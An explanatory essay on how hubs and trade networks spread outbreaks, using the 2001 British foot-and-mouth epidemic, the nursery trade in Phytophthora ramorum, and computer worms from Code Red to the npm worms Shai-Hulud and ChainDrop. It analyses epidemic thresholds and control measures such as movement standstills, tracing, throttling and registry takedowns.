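Suppose that 90 farms each buy one batch of animals and sell one, and that ten markets each receive 20 batches and send 20. Then ⟨k⟩ is 2.9, ⟨k_in·k_out⟩ is 40.9, and the threshold is 0.07. If the markets are replaced with five abattoirs that each receive 40 batches and five breeders that each send 40, every abattoir and breeder has 40 links, as each market did, and ⟨k⟩ is unchanged. But R0 is only 0.31, even if every movement transmits the infection, because a place is dangerous when it both receives and sends many batches. The breeders buy no animals, so they cannot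 catch the infection through trade, and the abattoirs catch it but send no animals on.

Defra found that people and vehicles also carried the virus out of infected abattoirs, which were the main source of several clusters of cases, including those in Anglesey and in Essex and Kent. The disease entered mid-Wales in a lorry that had carried infected sheep from Longtown the day before. A record of animal movements would show no animals moving on from the abattoirs and would not include the lorry.

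### Why a few hours in a market are enough

A market can infect more premises than a farm, even though it holds animals for only a few hours and a farm can stay infectious for weeks, because the number of batches that leave while a place is infectious matters more than how long it stays infectious. From the early cases, Green and colleagues estimated that about 40% of sheep movements from infected farms transmitted the virus, compared with 10% from markets. At those rates, a farm that sells one batch a week for four weeks would infect an average of 1.6 other premises, while a market that sends out 100 batches in a single day would infect ten.

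*Demographic structure and pathogen dynamics on the network of livestock movements* (Kao, Danon and colleagues, 2006) likewise treated markets as infectious for only one day, yet markets still contributed more to R0 than any other premises. In the simulations, a market becomes susceptible again after that day, so the next infected batch can make it infectious again.

A market can spread a disease even if no animal catches it there, because a sale can send infected animals to several farms. The sheep from Prestwick Hall had probably caught the virus too recently to infect others at Hexham, but the sale divided them among several buyers. At Longtown, infected sheep could also pass the virus to other sheep, people and vehicles.

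Sheep made the spread worse because they often show few signs of the disease, so buyers and vets had little reason to suspect them. February was also a busy month for sheep sales. The ministry first told the prime minister's office that about a million sheep movements had taken place, then raised the figure to about two million. Trade had also become more concentrated, as the number of auction markets in England and Wales had fallen from 380 in 1967 to 180.

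### What the movement records show

Nobody can reconstruct the full network of livestock movements in February 2001. According to *Sheep Movement Networks and the Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Britain has kept comprehensive computerized records of cattle movements since 1998, but of sheep movements only since 2002. Most studies therefore use data on later movements, which took place under new rules.

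In *Where diseases and networks collide* (2005), Mark Shirley and Steven Rushton analysed who had infected whom in the first three weeks of the epidemic. They found that contacts varied widely, both locally and across the country, and that the national variation contributed to the failure of the government's culling strategy. They favoured removing selected parts of the network. That would be hard to do during an epidemic, because investigators usually learn who infected whom only afterwards.

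Green and colleagues simulated outbreaks day by day using the recorded livestock movements of 2003 and 2004. Each simulation started with an infected farm and ran for four weeks. At the autumn peak in sheep trading, outbreaks that reached no market infected 0.4 other premises on average. Those that reached one market infected 3.8, and those that reached eight infected 61. This is partly because larger outbreaks have more chances to reach a market, so the figures overstate how much closing a market would reduce the spread.

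Kao and colleagues measured the largest group of premises in which chains of livestock movements lead from each member to every other. The virus could spread throughout such a group if every movement transmitted it. Between June and September 2003, the largest group in the sheep trade grew elevenfold, although the number of movements only about quadrupled. Simulated epidemics grew about fourteenfold. Kiss, Green and Kao (2006), in *The network of sheep movements within Great Britain*, also found that sheep movements peak in August and September.

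The group grows so fast because trade is mostly regional. Farms deal repeatedly with others around the same markets, and in late summer more movements connect these regional communities. Regional trade also meant that many movements led back to premises the virus had already reached, so an R0 just above 1 was not enough for a large epidemic. In the sheep network of May 2004, R0 had to exceed about 4. If every movement transmits the virus, the directed formula gives an R0 of 13.3, close to the 14.1 from the full matrix of contacts.

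Kao and colleagues then deleted movements from the network if they went from a farm to a market and the previous animals to arrive on that farm had come from a different market. These were only 3,825 of 52,637 sheep movements in four weeks, or 7%, but without them the largest group collapsed. Deleting the same number of movements at random had little effect. So instead of closing the markets, a programme might be able to inspect or delay the few movements that connect them, much as one would protect nodes with high betweenness.

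Such a programme would have to select movements by a rule, because a list of past trading partners soon goes out of date. Vernon (2011), in *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom*, found that most pairs of holdings linked by any movement had only a single movement between them in ten years. Kao, Green and colleagues (2007), in *Disease dynamics over very different time-scales*, found that the livestock network changes about as fast as a foot-and-mouth epidemic would spread, which makes it more like the constantly reshuffled network of mean-field theory than a fixed one. According to *Impact of regulatory perturbations to disease spread through cattle movements* (2012), models with dated movements and batch sizes can give substantially different predictions from static models.

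More recent studies examine spread before detection and the tracing of animals. *Animal Movements and FMDV Transmission during the High-Risk Period* (2023) studies Uruguay's epidemic of April 2001, in which the virus had probably reached more than 200 farms before it was detected. *Animal disease traceability* (2026) simulates outbreaks in the United States to evaluate better tracing of cattle. Tracing was slow in Britain in 2001, partly because dealers had resold sheep without any record. Officials began to follow up the Longtown sales on 25 February and were still writing to possible buyers on 8 March.

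### After the ban

About 94% of the infected premises caught the virus after the movement ban, and Defra attributes most cases to local spread. Markets had already spread the virus to many areas, and closing them could not stop neighbouring farms from infecting one another through shared workers, vehicles, straying animals and the air.

Green and colleagues' simulations show how the two kinds of spread differ. The table gives averages for outbreaks that start at the autumn peak. Each row adds something to the row above.

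| Included in the model | Premises infected | 10 km squares affected | Distance from the source of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep movements | 12 | 12 | 86 km |
| Cattle and pig movements | 62 | 52 | 86 km |
| Spread between holdings with the same occupier | 66 | 53 | 79 km |
| Local spread | 114 | 68 | 53 km |

Local spread increases the number of infected premises by about 70% but the affected area by only about 30%. Hub control is therefore most useful early, when it can keep a disease out of whole regions.

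Local spread can also sustain a large epidemic when markets contribute little. The 1967–68 outbreak infected 2,364 premises, more than in 2001, and spread mainly among cattle on the dairy farms of the Cheshire plain.

The Netherlands acted on its hubs sooner than Britain did. On 21 February, the day after Britain confirmed the disease, the Dutch banned sheep from markets, auctions and collection centres but still allowed movements directly between farms. The virus still reached 26 Dutch premises, and it probably arrived in calves from Ireland that had mixed with infected British sheep at a staging post in France. The Dutch ban could not cover that hub, but it may have helped to keep the outbreak small, along with culling and vaccination around the infected premises.

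### The dispute over culling neighbouring farms

With the markets closed, the government began in late March to slaughter susceptible animals on farms next to infected ones, whether or not the animals showed signs of disease. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that 8,570 farms lost their animals to pre-emptive culls of various kinds, about four for every infected farm.

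Two groups of modellers, one including Neil Ferguson and the other Matt Keeling, supported culling livestock on farms next to infected ones in 2001. An infected farm can spread the virus before anyone notices signs, so if each neighbour is culled only after it falls ill, the cull always lags behind the virus. In a model from the University of Warwick, killing livestock only on infected farms led to a much larger and longer epidemic. But this scenario also leaves out the culling of dangerous contacts, which was part of the traditional policy, so it does not isolate the effect of culling neighbours.

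The veterinary virologist Paul Kitching and colleagues argued in 2006 that untested models had driven a needless slaughter. Critics also pointed out that infections were already declining when the national cull began on 27 March, and the dates support this point. Daily confirmed cases peaked on 30 March. Signs take at least two or three days to appear, and farmers and vets then need time to notice and report them, so most farms confirmed at the peak had probably caught the virus before the cull started.

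The cull therefore probably did not turn the epidemic around, but it may have shortened it. The size of this effect is hard to measure because other things improved at the same time. In the first four weeks, only one infected farm in ten had its animals slaughtered within 24 hours of the farmer's report. The army arrived in Devon and Cumbria between 19 and 21 March, and better organization sped up the work.

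Modellers also had to make assumptions about the disputed farms. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, assumed that farms culled without a diagnosis had not been infectious, even if some were infected. According to *Foot-and-mouth disease epidemiology in relation to the physical, social and demographic farming*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, the models of 2001 predicted the overall spatial pattern well but were poor at finer detail, which is a serious weakness when a policy has to decide which neighbouring farms to cull.

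### The standstill

After the epidemic, the government introduced a standstill. A farm that received cattle, sheep or pigs had to wait 20 days before sending any animals out. In February 2002 Scotland shortened the wait to 13 days for sheep and cattle, with many exemptions, and in March 2003 England and Wales shortened it to six. The wait for pigs remained 20 days.

The rule reduces the effect of the product k_in·k_out by limiting how often a farm can both buy and sell within one infectious period. Under a six-day standstill, the dealer who bought sheep at Hexham on 13 February could not have taken them home and then sold them at Longtown on 15 February. The earliest possible sale would have been on 19 February, the day vets first suspected the disease. The wait also gives cattle and pigs time to show signs of infection, though it helps less with sheep.

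The six-day standstill seems to have made winter outbreaks much less dangerous. Kao and colleagues found little chance that sheep movements could cause a national epidemic in winter, the season when the 2001 epidemic began. *Contact structure and the Spread of Disease on livestock Networks*, by Kao, Green and Kiss, concludes that the standstill reduced the role of sheep movements, but that these movements could still spread the disease widely in early autumn. Without sheep records from before 2002, however, nobody can compare the whole network before and after the standstill, and some of the difference may have other causes.

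The remaining risk is considerable. When Kao and colleagues simulated outbreaks starting on ten sheep farms in Northumberland in September 2004, with the standstill in force, the virus spread about as far in three weeks as it had in 2001 before the ban. No season was safe if cattle and pig movements also spread the disease undetected for four weeks, although it is unlikely to go unnoticed that long in those animals.

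The standstill also applies only after animals arrive on a farm. It does not restrict a farm whose animals catch the virus from a neighbouring farm or through the air, so Prestwick Hall could still have sent its 16 sheep to Hexham unless it had recently bought livestock.

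## How did the nursery trade spread Phytophthora ramorum?

*Phytophthora ramorum* is a water mould, a microscopic, fungus-like organism that infects more than 100 kinds of plants. It causes sudden oak death, which has killed an estimated 30 to 45 million trees in the coastal forests of California and Oregon, according to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Officials on the Lookout for Sudden Oak Death Disease* (2019). It also kills Japanese larch, where the disease is called sudden larch death. Rhododendrons and camellias usually suffer only leaf spots and dying shoots, so infected plants can carry the organism wherever nurseries sell them.

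*Phytophthora ramorum* was in the plant trade before anyone had identified it. According to the *USA Phytophthora ramorum Nursery Chronology* (2026), researchers isolated it from rhododendrons in Germany and the Netherlands in 1993–94. In 2000, the British pathologist Clive Brasier recognized that it appeared identical to the organism on California's dying oaks.

Inspectors can easily miss an infected plant. Symptoms depend on the weather, and at one nursery in Los Angeles County a diseased camellia was found only after a series of rainstorms. *Commodity risk assessment of Quercus robur plants from the UK* cites studies reporting that some infected rhododendrons show no symptoms and that the organism can persist in roots and potting mix. Many *Phytophthora* species also form long-lived survival structures, according to *Susceptibility of Leaves from Commercially Important Ornamental Shrubs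 to Artificial Inoculation*, so destroying a diseased plant may leave the organism in the soil.

### The shipments of 2004 and 2019

On 8 March 2004, California confirmed *Phytophthora ramorum* on camellias at Monrovia Nursery, near Los Angeles. Goss, Larsen and colleagues (2009) report in *Population Genetic Analysis Infers Migration Pathways of Phytophthora ramorum in US Nurseries* that one large Californian nursery shipped millions of potentially infected plants to over 1,200 nurseries in 39 states that year. Turf Magazine gives figures of 2.3 million plants and 49 states for several West Coast nurseries combined.

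By December, inspectors had confirmed infections at 176 sites in 22 states. California, Oregon and Washington had 104 of these sites, Georgia had 16 and Texas 11. Most nurseries that received suspect plants therefore had no confirmed infection, but customers had already taken many of the plants home. British Columbia recalled plants from the public, tested 1,400 of them and found nine infected. About 1,500 more were still missing. If they were infected at the same rate, about ten diseased plants remained in gardens around Vancouver.

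Goss and colleagues compared 279 samples of the organism from nurseries in 19 states. The most common strain fell into two genetic groups, one in Connecticut, Oregon and Washington and the other in California and the remaining states. This agrees with the shipping records, since investigators had traced infections at three Connecticut nurseries to a nursery in Oregon. The organism also mutated during or after shipment, which makes it harder to identify the exact nursery an infection came from.

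In 2019, one nursery in Washington State and two in Canada shipped plants to a distributor in Oklahoma, which sent them on to 18 states. The Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Plant Disease Identified in Rhododendrons in Kansas* names the distributor as Park Hill Plants. About 1,600 rhododendrons went to retailers in Ohio alone, according to the Clermont Sun's *Ohio Department of Agriculture Sudden Oak Death Confirmed* (2019). The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS, 2019) reported that a routine national survey had found more than 50 infected rhododendrons in Indiana nurseries.

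Investigators later found that suspect plants might have reached 28 states. Federal laboratories confirmed more than 250 infected samples from 14 states, and two nurseries were the main sources. Canadian inspectors found no infection at the two nurseries they checked. Again, the warning came weeks or months after the plants were sold. In mid-July, the Missouri Department of Agriculture's *Sudden Oak Death confirmed in Missouri* (2019) told customers to destroy certain plants bought between March and June.

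### How plant trade differs from livestock trade

A nursery can keep infected plants for months, whereas a livestock market holds animals for a few hours. One nursery in Sacramento County began the official clean-up procedure in May 2017, and its plants and soil still tested positive the following April. By then, inspectors following its shipments had found infections at seven retail nurseries.

Records of who supplies whom are also much poorer, because traders treat their customer lists as commercially sensitive (Pautasso and Jeger, 2014, *Network epidemiology and plant trade networks*). Plant passports and the records of past investigations could fill some of the gap, but in 2014 nobody had used them to reconstruct the network.

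The trade is also layered, with producers selling mostly to wholesalers, wholesalers to retailers, and retailers to the public. Suppose ten producers each supply the same two wholesalers, and each wholesaler supplies 50 different retailers. An infection at one producer can reach both wholesalers and all 100 retailers, but can spread no further. The directed formula from the livestock trade, ⟨k_in·k_out⟩/⟨k⟩, gives an R0 of 8.3 for this network if every shipment transmits the infection. That figure is misleading because the formula assumes that links join nodes at random, whereas here no path leads back to a nursery that the infection has left.

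One infected producer with many customers can therefore cause a large outbreak like that of 2004, even if the trade is below an epidemic threshold. The infection keeps circulating only if some nurseries also buy from nurseries further down the chain or in the same layer. In one such case, four Washington nurseries received suspect plants in 2024 from an infected nursery in another state, which had bought three of the four infected varieties from a Washington nursery three years earlier.

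### Nurseries that both buy and sell

In 2009, Mathieu Moslonka-Lefebvre, Marco Pautasso and Mike Jeger studied what determines the epidemic threshold in small trade networks. They simulated infections on directed networks of 100 and 500 nodes with several densities of links. Some networks had mostly local links, some had random links, and some were scale-free. In some of the scale-free networks, the nodes with many incoming links also had many outgoing links. In others those nodes had few outgoing links, and in the rest the two numbers were unrelated.

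Two probabilities govern the model: that an infection persists in a node from one time step to the next, and that it passes along a link. A node's infection can take any value between zero and one, since usually only some of a nursery's plants are infected. While the infection is rare and links join nodes at random, it grows if

persistence + transmission × ⟨k_in·k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1

The table applies this condition to 100 nurseries with an average of three incoming and three outgoing links. In the uneven networks, ten nurseries have 12 incoming links and ten have 12 outgoing links. All other incoming and outgoing counts are two. Each figure is the lowest probability of transmission per link at which the infection grows.

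| Network | Persistence of 50% per step | Persistence of 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| All nurseries alike | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| The same ten nurseries buy and sell the most | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Buying and selling unrelated | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| The biggest buyers sell little, and the biggest sellers buy little | 0.19 | 0.038 |

Hubs halve the threshold if the same nurseries do most of both the buying and the selling. If buying and selling are unrelated, hubs make no difference, and if the biggest buyers sell little, the threshold is slightly higher than on the even network. In the simulations too, scale-free networks had a lower threshold than the others only when incoming and outgoing links were positively correlated, and could have a higher one when the correlation was negative. Across all the structures, a higher correlation went with a lower threshold, except in sparse networks, where clustering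 also mattered.

Persistence matters even more in this example, because raising it from 50% to 90% divides every threshold by five. Clearing infected stock and soil quickly could therefore achieve more than rearranging the trade.

Later simulations by the same group, with Tom Harwood and others, divided the nodes into producers, wholesalers and retailers. In the networks that were not scale-free, the correlation between incoming and outgoing links rose with the share of wholesalers and fell with the share of producers and retailers. Wholesalers are therefore the natural place to look for dangerous hubs. However, Pautasso and Jeger also report that the final size of a simulated epidemic depended strongly on the number of outgoing links from its starting node. A producer that buys no plants can thus start a very large outbreak, although it plays no part in keeping the infection circulating.

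These networks are too small to show how far the threshold would fall in a large trade. A hub among 100 nodes can have at most 99 customers, whereas the Californian nursery of 2004 had over 1,200. *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011) finds that the threshold on large scale-free networks approaches zero when incoming and outgoing links are highly correlated. The simulations also used invented networks with fixed links, so they cannot show how strong the correlation is in the real trade, or what happens when the organism reaches a forest.

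### Inspecting, tracing and certifying nurseries

Inspecting a large wholesaler protects all its customers at once, but only if the inspection finds the infection. In 2020, APHIS raised the number of samples it required from large nurseries under its programme from 199 to 332, aiming for a 95% chance of detecting the organism when 1% of plants are infected. If only 0.1% are infected, 332 random samples would miss the organism about 72% of the time, even with a perfect test. In a nursery with 100,000 plants, a miss would leave 100 infected plants on sale. Inspectors who look for diseased leaves should do better than random sampling, though not with plants that have no symptoms.

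Since 2004, federal rules have also required many West Coast nurseries to pass inspection and testing before they ship susceptible plants to other states. A nursery with a confirmed infection is supervised more closely and must normally pass six inspections in a row, two a year, before it can leave the programme. APHIS revised the rules in *Phytophthora ramorum; Regulated Areas, Regulated Establishments, and Testing Protocols* (2019). It dropped the general requirements for "regulated areas" and told inspectors of certain nurseries to consider other possible sources of infection as well as plants.

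Past infection is a good predictor of where *P. ramorum* will be found again. In spring 2026, inspectors found it at six of the eight Californian nurseries they rechecked because of earlier infections. As with repeated gonorrhoea, the nurseries may be getting reinfected, or treatment may be failing to clear the infection. But a programme that selects nurseries by past infection can miss a hub with no record of it. Washington's only nursery under federal supervision completed its six clean inspections and left the programme in May 2018. The Washington wholesaler linked to the 2019 shipments signed a supervision agreement only after inspectors had found the infection.

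Once an infection is known, the nursery must list the susceptible plants it shipped in the previous 12 months. Inspectors then visit the recipients (trace-forward) and look for the supplier the infection came from (trace-back). This concentrates inspections where infection is likely. By October 2004, the general national survey had covered 3,095 sites and found the organism at only 15, while tracing had repeatedly found clusters of infection among Monrovia's customers.

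Tracing is much less effective once plants reach the public. When Washington traced one shipment in 2020, retailers had already sold most of the plants to customers nobody could identify. Inspectors found 37 rhododendrons of one variety in gardens, and at least six were infected. Checking plants on arrival avoids this problem. A botanical garden in Washington keeps new plants in a holding area, where staff found one infected plant in November 2025 and another in March 2026.

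Quarantines around infected woodland restrict the movement of plants out of a county. They help because infection can pass from trees to nursery stock. One infected nursery in Marin County kept plants beside diseased bay laurels. But quarantines cover only places where the organism is known to live in the wild. In early 2026, tracing from a nursery in a quarantined Californian county led inspectors to a supplier outside the quarantine, where they found infected camellias of several varieties.

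The organism is still in the trade after more than two decades of these controls. In 2025, APHIS confirmed it at 24 nurseries in seven states. Eleven of those nurseries were new locations, and the agency's investigations involved 17 states. Minnesota had its first detection late that year. By August 2026, Oregon had found it at 13 nurseries, including six wholesalers that ship to other states. These numbers are far below the 176 sites of 2004, but the amount of testing has changed too much for a direct comparison.

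### Once it reaches the forest

Pautasso and Jeger describe a study of England and Wales from 2003 to 2006, in which infected nurseries and garden centres tended to lie within a kilometre of infected woods and historic gardens. This suggests that trade helped the organism escape, although some infections may have spread from the woods and gardens to the nurseries and garden centres. In Oregon, a strain previously known only from nurseries was found in wild vegetation in 2021.

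*Phytophthora ramorum* can escape from a nursery without causing an epidemic. In 2018, a survey of 47 streams in seven US states found the pathogen in six streams, all associated with previously infected nurseries. Some of these nurseries' streams had first tested positive about ten years earlier. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025, nearly 600 stream samples from nine eastern states tested negative.

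In 2009, foresters in south-west England found *P. ramorum* killing Japanese larch in plantations, and within a few years it was also killing larch in Wales, Northern Ireland and western Scotland. Infected larch needles release large numbers of spores, which rain and wind carry to nearby trees. Tracing suppliers and stopping shipments cannot prevent this spread.

Suppose trade introduces the organism to one new wood each year, and local spread increases the number of infected woods by half each year. Ten years after the first introduction, 171 woods would be infected. The total would be 58 if trade had stopped after the first introduction, and 150 if it had stopped after the fifth. Controlling nursery hubs can therefore prevent most of the damage only if it begins very early.

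After that, control has to target the trees that spread the infection. Felling larch is a kind of hub removal, since larches produce so many of the spores, but foresters have to find the infected trees first and fell them faster than the organism spreads. *Combining Inferential and Deductive Approaches to Estimate the Potential Geographical Range* reports that the organism kept invading new forest sites in Oregon and parts of Europe despite attempts to eradicate it. *Invasive Forest Pests* (2006), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that few programme managers thought they could remove it from the wild, even after over a million nursery plants had been destroyed.

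More recent rules reflect this. In 2025, California added all of Del Norte County to its official zone of infestation, five years after trying to contain the organism in one part of the county. The European Union now requires extensive action only against strains from outside its borders, and regulates its own strains mainly to keep them out of plants sold for planting. Keeping foreign strains out is still worthwhile because they could introduce the second mating type that the organism needs to reproduce sexually. Goss and colleagues found that nearly all known European samples were of one mating type, and all tested samples of the two North American strains were of the other.

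## Which networks do computer worms spread on?

Whoever writes a computer worm chooses how it finds new machines, whereas *Phytophthora ramorum* can spread only through trade, rain and wind. As Draief and colleagues point out, that choice defines the network the worm can spread on. The same computers can form a network with hubs for one worm and an even network for another. Protecting hubs works fairly well against worms that follow people's contacts, but hardly at all against worms that try addresses at random. It can work very well against worms that spread in software packages, but there the accounts that can publish software are hubs as much as the packages are.

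### Worms that follow stored contacts

An email worm sends copies of itself to addresses that it finds on an infected machine. Most email worms need the recipient to open an attachment, so some researchers call them viruses. The nodes of the network are people, and a link runs from one person to another if the second person's address is in the first person's address book.

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped the network formed by email address books at a large university. They included the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. Only 4,581 of them had an address book, which listed an average of 12.4 other people in the network. The network therefore had 57,029 links, or 3.4 per user.

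The network had hubs but was not scale-free. The share of people who appeared in at least *n* address books halved each time *n* rose by about six. Address book sizes varied more, but very large books were still rarer than under a power law.

In the livestock and nursery trades, hubs lower the threshold only if the places that receive a lot also send a lot. The email users met the same condition, since people with large address books tended to appear in many other people's address books (a correlation of 0.53). Newman and colleagues' statistics imply that a person at the end of a random link had about 16 address-book entries, nearly five times the average. If links joined people at random, the threshold would be a transmission probability of about 0.06 per link, compared with 0.30 if everyone had the average number of entries.

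Newman and colleagues then assumed the worst case, in which every copy of the worm infects its recipient. A large outbreak would reach about 9,100 people, or 54% of the network, and most of the others had no links. Protecting people at random reduced this number slowly, while protecting those with the largest address books reduced it sharply and nearly eliminated the outbreak once about 10% of the network was immune.

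They called this promising, but 10% of the network is about 1,700 people, more than a third of everyone who had an address book. Two years later, the same three researchers and a colleague judged that 10% was probably too many for targeting to be effective (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, 2004). They also studied the messages that people in a large corporate department exchanged over four months, because some worms, such as Klez, spread to recent correspondents. Stopping an epidemic there would require protecting the best-connected 87% of people.

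Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, drew the opposite conclusion from email traffic at Kiel University. They found that the number of correspondents per address followed a power law with an exponent of 1.81, and recommended checking the hub addresses more strictly for viruses. The two results need not conflict, because colleagues in one department probably write to so many of each other that their network would stay connected without any small group of them.

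*Email Worm Modeling and Defense* objects that the university map left out mailing lists, which can add a great many links, and that most email worms use every address on a machine, not only those in the address book. The true network may therefore look quite different. Mailing lists would make the network easier to infect but also give defenders an obvious place to act, because a list with 5,000 members usually depends on one mail server, which can screen every message.

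How fast such worms spread is also uncertain. According to Zou, Towsley and Gong, the network models that earlier researchers applied to email worms greatly overestimate the worms' speed.

### Worms that scan addresses

Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and WannaCry (2017) spread by trying numerical Internet addresses, largely at random, so an infected machine could reach almost any vulnerable one without using anyone's contacts.

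Their growth follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and s the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per second. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, so each try reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. If a share i of the vulnerable machines is already infected, only a fraction 1 − i of those tries produces a new infection:

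di/dt = ri(1 − i), where r = sN/2^32

This is the equation for an even network without recovery. At first the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/r seconds, and growth slows as the vulnerable machines run out.

David Moore and colleagues measured doubling times of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. The formula implies that each Slammer machine tried about 4,700 addresses per second, close to the roughly 4,000 they measured directly. Starting from a single machine, Code Red should have infected half of its targets in about 11 hours, and Slammer in a little over two minutes. Code Red actually infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. After about three minutes, Slammer's traffic clogged the network and slowed its spread, but the worm still reached 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

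WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Europol. A researcher halted most of its spread on the first day by registering an Internet domain that the worm checked before it ran.

Balthrop and colleagues argue that protecting hubs cannot stop such worms, because every machine has about the same number of links. The table shows what share of machines would have to be immune if infected machines stayed infected for a day on average. It also shows the effect of limiting every machine to one new connection per second.

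| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Addresses tried per second, from the formula | 4 | 4,700 |
| R0 | 27 | 7,000 |
| Share of machines to immunize | 96% | 99.99% |
| Doubling time with the limit | 2.3 hours | 11 hours |
| R0 with the limit | 7 | 1.5 |
| Share to immunize with the limit | 86% | 34% |

Balthrop and colleagues propose throttling as the alternative, which means limiting the rate of new connections. The Nimda worm, their example, tried about 400 new machines per second, whereas ordinary computers contacted at most about one new web server per second. A limit at the ordinary rate would slow Nimda 400-fold, so a day's spread would take more than a year, and users would barely notice the limit. Throttling gives people time to write and install patches, though it does not cure any machine.

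This works on any network, even if nobody knows in advance how the worm finds its targets. But the worm's traffic has to look different from normal traffic. Code Red was slow enough that the limit in the table slows it only by a factor of about four. An email worm might be even slower to begin with. At one message per second, it would get through an address book of 1,000 people in 17 minutes, so email needs a much stricter limit.

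Throttling also has to be nearly universal. If only half of all machines had a limit that slowed Nimda 400-fold, the other half would still spread it at full speed, and the worm's growth rate would only halve. With 90% of machines limited, growth would be about ten times slower.

Balthrop and colleagues also argue against relying on hubs because a worm can use several networks at once, and its author can change how it spreads if defenders protect one of them well. Nimda, for example, both scanned addresses and copied itself between machines that shared an administrator. In a corporate network of 382 machines linked by shared administrators, the machines had only four distinct degrees, and the links were too dense for protecting selected machines to work.

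Protecting selected accounts might still work. One account with administrator rights on 100 machines creates 4,950 links among them, and withdrawing those rights removes all of these links except those that other accounts also create. The account is the hub, although it is not a node on a map of machines.

The address network isn't perfectly even either. Balthrop and colleagues note that some parts of it are invisible to others, while machines inside one company can usually reach each other. WannaCry tried addresses on both the local network and the Internet, so a single exposed machine could let it into a company otherwise closed to outside connections. Protecting exposed machines is worthwhile for the same reason as protecting a bridge between communities.

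### How software packages spread a worm

Most programs include packages of other people's code, which programmers install from a public registry. Installing a package also installs any others it depends on. The largest registry is npm, which holds JavaScript packages.

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues analysed the 676,539 packages in the npm registry as of April 2018 in *Small World with High Risks* (2019). An average package depended, directly or indirectly, on about 80 packages by 40 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. The five most influential packages each reached between 20% and 25% of the registry. Together, 20 maintainers reached more than half of it, and 391 maintainers each reached over 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015.

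This concentration suits targeted protection. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers, fewer than one in 1,000, would halve the number of unvetted maintainers that an average package relies on. Checking the code of the 300 most influential packages would likewise halve the number of unchecked packages it relies on, but would take far more work, because a single round of new releases from the top 400 contains over 100,000 changed lines. These figures are old, and they measure potential reach. Many programs are locked to a particular version of a package, so they would not receive a malicious update straight away.

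A worm can spread further through package dependencies only if it finds publishing credentials on a machine that installed an infected package. It can then release infected versions of the packages those credentials control, which other people install. Most people who install packages have no such credentials, so their machines don't pass the worm on, like abattoirs in the livestock trade. A build machine, which assembles and publishes a company's software automatically, is more like a livestock market because it installs many packages and can often publish many.

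Suppose that 100 machines per hour install the packages that one set of credentials controls, and that one machine in 100 holds publishing credentials of its own. If infected versions stay available for three hours, each set of stolen credentials leads to three more on average, and the worm grows. If the registry removes them after 30 minutes, the average falls to 0.5, and the worm dies out. A registry can therefore push R0 below 1 by removing infected versions quickly, without protecting any hubs.

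### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

The first worm to spread widely in this way was Shai-Hulud, which infected hundreds of npm packages in September 2025. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on 14 September, then removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) credits timely action by the company and maintainers with preventing an endless stream of attacks. GitHub was judging its own work, however, and a second wave followed within ten weeks. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-hulud 2.0 Npm Worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages in the second wave. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists further waves in April, May and June 2026.

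On 4 August 2026, a descendant called ChainDrop infected npm. An attacker took over one maintainer's account and released infected versions of 11 packages. The worm spread to another 433 packages in under four hours, for a total of 444 packages and 2,212 versions. The primary analysis is *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity.

Other reports put its size at anything from 400 to over 1,300 packages, mostly because some count versions (individual releases) rather than packages. SecurityWeek explains that the worm republished many old versions of the packages it reached, so there were about five infected versions per package. Microsoft reported more than 400 packages, and Integrity360 reported 452 packages and 2,251 versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) counted over 1,300 versions, which TechRadar's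 *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* took for a number of packages.

It is harder to explain why two articles cite different package counts from the security company Aikido. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* cites 868, while Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, cites a little over 430. The larger count is about twice the smaller, so it may include double counting, or packages that Aikido found later.

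The two billion monthly installs are not infections either. By Likhith's figures, the 11 original packages alone had about 515 million downloads a week, which accounts for the whole total, but most of those downloads happened when no infected version was available. The most popular of the 11, keyv, had an infected version as its latest release for about 100 minutes. At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in that time, many of them of an older, clean version.

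The number of packages overstates how widely the worm spread, because one set of credentials can control dozens of them. Three groups of packages, each published under a shared name, made up 293 of the 433 that the worm reached, and 14 such groups made up all but 26. If each group had one publisher, the worm spread to at most about 40 publishers. A company that let each credential publish only one package would have limited the damage considerably.

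The outbreak also shows the limits of protecting the most popular packages. One maintainer's account controlled the packages with nearly all the downloads, so protecting that account could have prevented the outbreak. But once the worm had other credentials, it spread through individual companies' packages, many of which would not be on a list of the registry's hubs.

### Takedown and reinfection

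A registry can stop an infected version from spreading by withdrawing it, because nearly everyone installs packages from the same place. npm started withdrawing versions 64 minutes after the ChainDrop outbreak began, but the worm kept publishing for more than two and a half hours after that. By that evening all 11 original packages were back to safe versions, but at least two of the other packages still had an infected version as their latest release.

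Withdrawing a package does not clean the machines that have already installed it or cancel the credentials the worm has stolen. Many companies also keep their own copies of packages in private registries. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that infections continued for weeks after the main containment in November 2025, partly through overlooked dependencies.

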